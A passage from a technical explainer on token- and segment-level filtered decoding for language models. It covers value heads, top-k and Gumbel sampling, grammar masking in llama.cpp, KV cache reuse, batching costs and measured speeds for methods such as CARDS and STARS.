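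Scoring a token by its best possible ending is right for a search that can find that ending. The threshold filter lets π choose among the tokens that pass, so the chance of a bad ending matters too. With yes-or-no labels, the best-ending score would be nearly useless as a filter. Almost any unfinished text has some acceptable continuation, even if it is only one that breaks off and apologises, so almost every token would score 1.

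An operator could train the same kind of head on the base policy's labels instead, but each response then provides a label for only one of the tens of thousands of outputs at each position. The outputs for rare tokens would get the least training, and those tokens matter most where the common ones fail. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) cites evidence that standard methods for learning a score per action work poorly with so many actions. It instead uses a value function of the text with the token added, which provides the same information through a single output, whatever the vocabulary size.

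All-token heads are also less flexible than models that read each candidate token. Their scores form a table with a row for every text and a column for every token. If the head multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the table's rank (the number of independent patterns needed to build it) is limited by the length of the hidden state. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) shows that a model that reads each candidate can fit tables of higher rank. But the tables such models learned in practice had low rank, so the simpler head may lose little accuracy.

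With the all-token head, Rashid and colleagues can compute the maximum over next tokens in a single training pass, whereas an ordinary head would need one pass per token. The filter could be trained the same way, with the average weighted by π in place of the maximum. This would push the scores towards the averaging property, whose failure produces dead ends in the middle of a response, but it would not guarantee that the property holds. Rashid and colleagues did not try this change.

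### Keeping only the most probable tokens

A common shortcut is to score only the k most probable tokens. ARGS, one of the baselines in Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, does this, then picks the token with the highest sum of probability and weighted value. FaRMA's decoder also keeps only k tokens, but it selects them after adding the reward to the log-probability.

If a filter scores only the k most probable tokens under π, its output is the filtered policy restricted to those tokens. The total variation distance from the full filtered policy is the share of the acceptance mass that lies outside that set. This share can be large even when the ignored tokens have little base probability. Suppose they hold 2% of the base probability and the filter accepts all of them. If the total acceptance mass Z is 0.9, the distance is about 0.02, but if Z is 0.04, it is 0.5. The error therefore tends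 to be largest at positions where the filter rejects the most probability.

Scoring k tokens in Gumbel order avoids this problem with the same number of scores. Any passing token can be returned, and those that are have the right odds. The error is also easier to notice, because it occurs only when the sampler falls back. The top-k shortcut can find a passing token every time and still never return half of the tokens it should. Without the Gumbel noise, the method checks tokens in order of probability and always returns the most probable one that passes, which is C in the five-token example. Lipkin and colleagues report finding this kind of search in part of Outlines, a library for structured output.

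If the operator always samples the base model with top-k, π already excludes the other tokens, so scoring only the top k doesn't change the target. Top-k changes the target only when it is added to reduce the number of tokens scored.

### Drawing once, then masking

Programs that enforce a grammar often combine the two approaches. They draw one token from the unfiltered model and check it. If it fails, they check the whole vocabulary, mask the tokens that fail, and draw from the rest. A passing token y comes from the first draw with probability π(y), and from the second with probability (1 − Z) × π(y)/Z. These add up to π(y)/Z, so the method is exact.

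*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) calls this opportunistic masking and credits it to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. It helps most when building the mask is slow. In the paper's tests on generating C code with Mistral 7B, full masking ran at 0.41 times the speed of unconstrained generation and opportunistic masking at 0.78 times. For plain JSON, where building the mask was already fast, the speed rose from 0.88 to 0.96 times.

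The technique is still in use. martindevans (2025) added it to LLamaSharp, a C# library based on llama.cpp, in *Grammar Resampling*, explaining that a grammar takes more compute the more tokens it has to check. That December, ggerganov (2025) restored it to llama.cpp in *common : restore grammar-based rejection sampling*.

As martindevans describes it, the first draw runs the full sampling pipeline without the grammar. If the grammar rejects the token, a second draw applies the grammar and then runs the pipeline. This is exact if the pipeline only sets a temperature, but not if it also truncates the distribution. With top-p at 0.9 in the five-token example, the first draw can return only A, B or C, and only C passes the filter, which happens 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the filter runs before the truncation, and both C and D survive. The program therefore returns D 27% of the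 time. Truncating first would never return D, and filtering first would return it 32% of the time, so the output distribution matches neither.

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), on translating ordinary language into formal queries, proves that greedy decoding produces the same tokens with or without a mask until the first token that the mask rejects. A program can therefore generate the whole output without the mask, check it afterwards, and regenerate only from the first rejected token.

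Masking after one failure takes far too much computation for a value filter with an ordinary head. If 95% of first draws pass and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, this hybrid scores about 1,600 tokens per position on average, while adaptive rejection scores at most 1.05. The practical equivalent is to try the first token in Gumbel order and, if it fails, score the next 39 together. Einbinder and colleagues' program already works in these two steps, but it draws the 39 further candidates independently, so they can include repeats, and its published pseudocode computes a new estimate for each repeat.

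## What repeated resampling costs at decoding time

Once the model has computed the next-token probabilities, drawing a token takes almost no computation. The program picks a random number and looks up which token it falls on, so 40 draws take hardly longer than one. Scoring a candidate takes far more computation, because the language model has to run the candidate through all its layers to produce the hidden state that V̂ takes as input. The classifier that turns this state into a score adds very little computation by comparison.

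*Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) describes a similar design, in which a small classifier reads the hidden state with the candidate appended. Other methods call a separate reward model once for each candidate. Li and colleagues note that such a call takes about as much computation as a call to the language model, because reward models are typically fine-tuned language models.

### Reusing the pass that scored a token

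Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value (unrelated to the value function V). When the model processes a new token, each layer compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens to calculate how much of each one's value to use. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the program stores them in the KV cache and processes only the new token at each step.

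Scoring a candidate adds one key and one value per layer to the cache. If the candidate passes, the program keeps these entries, which the next step needs. If the candidate fails, the program deletes them, and the rest of the cache remains valid.

According to HenDav, the released classifier reads the candidate's final hidden state, the same vector from which the model computes its next logits. The forward pass that scored an accepted token can therefore also supply the probabilities for the next position. Unfiltered generation also needs one pass per token, so a candidate accepted on the first try adds only the classifier's own computation, about half a percent.

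A program that discards the pass that scored a token has to run the token through the model again after accepting it. This would halve the speed even if the filter never rejected anything. The pseudocode from Einbinder and colleagues does not specify whether the program reuses the pass. An operator can find out by setting c to zero, so that every token is accepted, and comparing the speed with that of ordinary sampling. If the program reuses the pass, the two speeds should be nearly equal.

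A separate reward model needs its own forward pass to score each candidate. It has its own layers and cache, and its hidden states can't be used to compute the language model's next-token probabilities. If the two models are the same size, the computation per token at least doubles, even when the filter accepts every candidate.

### One at a time, all at once, or in two steps

The program can score candidates one after another, or run several through the model side by side in a single round. One at a time, the loop scores (1 − (1 − Z)ᴷ)/Z tokens on average and needs as many rounds. If it scores all K together, it needs one round but always processes K tokens. Einbinder and colleagues score one candidate first and the other K − 1 together if it fails, which on average takes

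1 + (1 − Z)(K − 1) tokens in 2 − Z rounds.

The table gives the averages for K = 40, assuming that the program reuses the accepted candidate's pass.

| Acceptance mass Z | One at a time | All 40 at once | One, then 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.02 tokens, 1.02 rounds | 40 tokens, 1 round | 1.78 tokens, 1.02 rounds |
| 0.5 | 2 tokens, 2 rounds | 40 tokens, 1 round | 20.5 tokens, 1.5 rounds |
| 0.22 | 4.5 tokens, 4.5 rounds | 40 tokens, 1 round | 31.4 tokens, 1.78 rounds |
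| 0.05 | 17.4 tokens, 17.4 rounds | 40 tokens, 1 round | 38.1 tokens, 1.95 rounds |
| 0 | 40 tokens, 40 rounds | 40 tokens, 1 round | 40 tokens, 2 rounds |

If the program keeps the earliest-drawn token that passes the filter, the three schedules differ only in speed, and which is fastest depends on how busy the GPU is.

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that generation with small batches tends to be memory-bound. The GPU then spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and part of its computing capacity sits idle. It fetches the weights once per round, whether the round contains one candidate or 39, so extra candidates add almost no time and the total time depends on the number of rounds. When a server has enough requests to use all its computing capacity, the time depends on the number of tokens instead.

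Let t₁ be the time for a round with one candidate and t₃₉ the time for a round with 39. For the two-step schedule,

mean time per position = t₁ + (1 − Z) × t₃₉.

If t₃₉ equals t₁, a position with Z = 0.22 takes 1.78 times as long as in unfiltered generation. If t₃₉ is 39 times t₁, it takes 31.4 times as long. With Z = 0.98, the two figures are 1.02 and 1.78, so a mild filter is practical even on a busy machine.

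Jumping from one candidate to 39 wastes tokens at moderate values of Z. If the program instead scored batches of 1, 4, 8 and 27, stopping after the first batch with a passing token, a position with Z = 0.22 would take an average of 7.5 tokens and 2.1 rounds. That is a quarter as many tokens as with the single jump, but a third of a round more. A dead end would take four rounds instead of two.

### Measured speed

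Einbinder and colleagues measured the filter's generation speed in tokens per second on a cluster with H200 GPUs. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, with standard errors between 0.4 and 1.4.

| α | HH-RLHF, K = 10 | HH-RLHF, K = 40 | HH-RLHF, K = 80 | BeaverTails, K = 10 | BeaverTails, K = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.8 |
| 0.25 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 66.0 |
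| 0.45 | 62.9 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| 0.65 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 51.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 0.85 | 48.8 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 57.5 | 50.4 |

On HH-RLHF, raising α from 0.05 to 0.85 at K = 10 reduces the speed by 30%. Raising K from 10 to 80 reduces it by 5% at α = 0.05 and by 18% at α = 0.85. The formula explains the difference, since a higher α makes the first candidate fail more often and every failure adds a full round, whereas K affects only the size of that round. At α = 0.05, the program never draws a second batch for most responses, so K makes no difference to them.

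Extra candidates also add little time on a lightly loaded GPU. At α = 0.85, scoring 80 candidates instead of 10 whenever the first one fails adds an average of about 4.5 milliseconds per generated token. That is less than a third of the roughly 14 milliseconds a token takes in total at the mildest setting.

At K = 10, the time per token rises from 14.3 milliseconds at α = 0.05 to 20.5 at α = 0.85. If a round with nine candidates takes as long as a round with one, the first candidate must fail in at least 43% of positions at α = 0.85. This estimate is rough because it treats the average speed as if it came from one long response. The high failure rate is consistent with the frequent fallbacks at this setting. On BeaverTails, where fallbacks were rare, the same change in α slowed generation by only 18%.

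The team also compared the filter with controlled decoding, ARGS and the token-level version of CARDS, giving every method the same V̂ and 40 candidates. They describe the speeds as "relatively competitive", with a slight slowdown for the filter and CARDS at stronger settings. On HH-RLHF, however, the slowdown was more than slight, as the filter with K = 40 fell from 68.9 to 44.7 tokens per second.

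Controlled decoding and ARGS score 40 candidates at every position, and they kept up with the filter only because the GPU had spare capacity. At a position with Z = 0.98, the filter scores 1.78 tokens on average, so it should be much faster than both on a saturated server. The comparison also leaves out the unfiltered model, so it doesn't show how much a mild filter slows decoding.

The team's second implementation runs on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and is faster than the first. Its speed is similar at α = 0.05 and α = 0.85 but falls as K increases, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table. The vLLM version may score all K candidates together at every position. That would explain the difference, because the number of rounds would not depend on how often candidates fail. If so, a small K matters much more for this version, which may be why HenDav's recommended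 configuration uses eight candidates.

### What the averages hide

An average speed combines responses in which the filter rejects nothing with responses in which it rejects candidates repeatedly. Suppose a 200-token response has 190 positions where every candidate passes and ten where Z = 0.02. The two-step schedule needs 210 rounds on average, only slightly more than the 200 of unfiltered generation. Scoring one candidate at a time needs about 467 rounds, 277 of them at the ten difficult positions.

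At 14 milliseconds a round, a dead end takes more than half a second per token if the program scores 40 candidates one by one, and the user sees a pause. A response stuck in dead ends for 200 tokens would take almost two minutes instead of three seconds. The two-step schedule never needs more than two rounds per position, so it is a sensible default for an interactive system even though it scores more tokens.

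A server normally generates responses for many users in a batch, sampling one token for each response per round. If it waits until every response has an accepted token before moving on, one rejection delays the whole batch. With 64 responses and an acceptance probability of Z = 0.98 at each position, the chance that at least one first candidate is rejected is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. The batch needs 1.75 rounds per token on average, compared with 1.02 for a single response.

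The server can avoid most of this delay by scoring the 39 extra candidates for one response in the same round as it processes the next token of the other 63 responses. That round contains 102 tokens instead of 64, and whether it takes noticeably longer depends on how much computing capacity is free.

When a server has no free capacity, extra candidates reduce the number of users it can handle. With Z = 0.98 everywhere, scoring candidates one at a time would reduce the server's total output by 2%, and the two-step schedule with K = 40 would reduce it by 44%. Scoring eight candidates at every position would cut output to an eighth. A schedule that looks best in a test with one user can therefore be a poor choice for a busy service.

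Candidates also take up memory. For each token, Mistral-7B stores eight keys and eight values in each of its 32 layers, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 128 kilobytes per token, or about 65 megabytes for a text of 500 tokens. If all 40 candidates share the cached text, they add only five megabytes. But if the program copies the cache for every candidate, one response takes 2.6 gigabytes, and 50 simultaneous responses take about 130 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H200.

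A filter that uses a lot of GPU memory could delay replies even to users whose own conversations never trigger it. Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* that when GPU memory fills up, the server evicts cached data and has to recompute it for the next request that needs it. They describe moving the evicted data to ordinary memory or storage and loading it back, which avoids the recomputation but still takes time.

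### Restrictions of the released plugin

HenDav's plugin for vLLM uses eager execution by default when serving. In this mode, the program launches each GPU operation separately instead of replaying a sequence prepared in advance. Launching takes time in every round, and it can be a considerable share of the round's total time with a small model, because the rounds are short. The plugin also has a compiled mode, but it handles only one response at a time, so a server with several simultaneous users can't benefit from it.

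Eager execution also rules out some of vLLM's other speed features. One example from August 2026 is adaptive verification, a form of speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Adaptive verification does not support eager execution because it estimates each step's time from the prepared sequences (vLLM, 2026). An operator who already uses such a feature would lose its speedup by installing the filter, in addition to the time spent on scoring.

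The plugin replaces vLLM's standard worker, the component that runs the model on the GPU, with its own. In HenDav's example, the operator sets the threshold and the number of candidates when loading the model, not for each request. The classifier runs at full 32-bit precision and takes about 134 megabytes, roughly 1% of the memory that Mistral-7B needs.

### Filtering whole segments

A sampler can also draw a segment of several tokens before it checks the score, and discard the whole segment if the check fails. If each segment is one token, this is the usual filter, and if the segment is the complete response, it is whole-response rejection. The proof for single tokens also applies to segments, so with a hard threshold and unlimited redraws, an accepted segment is an exact sample from the base policy's distribution conditioned on passing the check.

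In its original form, CARDS ends a segment where the model is uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase or idea. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. A limit on segment length, for example 32 tokens, keeps the sampler from using many passes on a few very long segments.

Li and colleagues compared CARDS with other methods on HH-RLHF. The table shows the average number of model calls per response for Llama-7B. The call counts imply responses of 128 tokens.

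| Method | Language model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 responses | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Whole-response rejection | 2,554 | 20 | 224.3 |
| ARGS, 40 candidates per token | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN, another segment method | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS called the reward model 130 times less often than ARGS, but it called the language model 6.5 times as often. It therefore generated about 6.5 tokens for each one it kept and threw away 85% of its text. Its segments averaged 21 tokens, calculated by dividing its language model calls by its reward model calls. With Mistral-7B, it generated 4.3 tokens for each one it kept and took 48.4 minutes per 100 responses.

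Li and colleagues report that CARDS cuts decoding time by about 70%. That is correct relative to best-of-n and ARGS, but the saving over TreeBoN is 21%. The comparison with best-of-n also seems to depend on how the team ran it. In the table, best-of-n and CARDS both take 50 to 55 milliseconds per call, which suggests that the program made the calls one after another. Sun and colleagues point out that best-of-n can generate all its responses in parallel, so n has little effect on the waiting time. On a GPU with enough memory for 20 responses, best-of-n could well be faster for the user than CARDS, though it would still process three times as many tokens.

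The trade-off between tokens and segments can be written as a formula. Let A be the share of segments that pass, B the number of tokens in a segment, and s the time for a scoring call divided by the time for a language model pass. Counting calls made one after another, the time per kept token, in units of one language model pass, is

- (1 + s/B)/A for segments,
- 1 + s/Z for single tokens with a separate scorer,
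- about 1/Z for single tokens with a classifier that reads the language model's hidden state and a program that reuses the accepted pass.

For B = 20, A = 0.5 and Z = 0.9, segments and single tokens both take 2.1 passes per kept token if the scorer is as large as the language model (s = 1). If the scorer is a classifier on the hidden state, single tokens take 1.1 passes, while segments still take at least two. Segments save time mainly when each scoring call is slow. The value filter's scoring is part of a pass that the model has to make anyway, so segments would usually waste more than they save.

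How A compares with Z depends on how quickly the value changes. With an exact V, the averaging property gives A and Z the same lower bound, whatever the segment length. But the value usually moves further over 20 tokens than over one, so a segment is more likely than a single token to end below the threshold. However, a sampler that checks only at the ends of segments is unaffected by brief dips in between, so it would alter fewer acceptable responses for the same c, or could use a higher c for the same false-intervention rate.

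The better argument for segments is accuracy. An ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, may misjudge a text that stops mid-phrase. Li and colleagues found that segment scores agreed better with full-response scores when segments ended at uncertain points than when they had a fixed length. Their method can therefore use an existing reward model without training a value function.

In *STARS*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) use segments of a fixed number of tokens with the same kind of acceptance rule. They argue that finding the uncertain points takes additional computation. Fixed lengths should also make batching easier, because all responses in a batch reach the end of a segment in the same round and the reward model can score them together. With CARDS, segments end at different times, and Li and colleagues name efficient batching as an open problem. Fixed lengths do not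 remove the delay from rejections, however, since one response may need many attempts at a segment while others in the batch need only one. The published STARS loop has no limit on the number of attempts.

Quamar and colleagues chose best-of-10 as their main baseline because it used about the same amount of computation as STARS. This implies that STARS generates roughly ten tokens for each one it keeps. Across six models and three datasets, STARS had a higher win rate against ordinary sampling than best-of-10 did in 10 of 18 comparisons, and a lower one in the other eight. Most of the differences were under three percentage points, about the size of the sampling error with 300 prompts. Rejecting segments early therefore gave no clear gain in quality over using the same amount of computation to generate ten full responses and pick the best.

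Sampling by segment also delays the text the user sees. The token filter never takes back an accepted token, so a chat program can display each one immediately, whereas a segment sampler has to hold back the whole segment until it passes. At the speed in the table, CARDS with Llama-7B would display a burst of about 21 tokens every seven or eight seconds.
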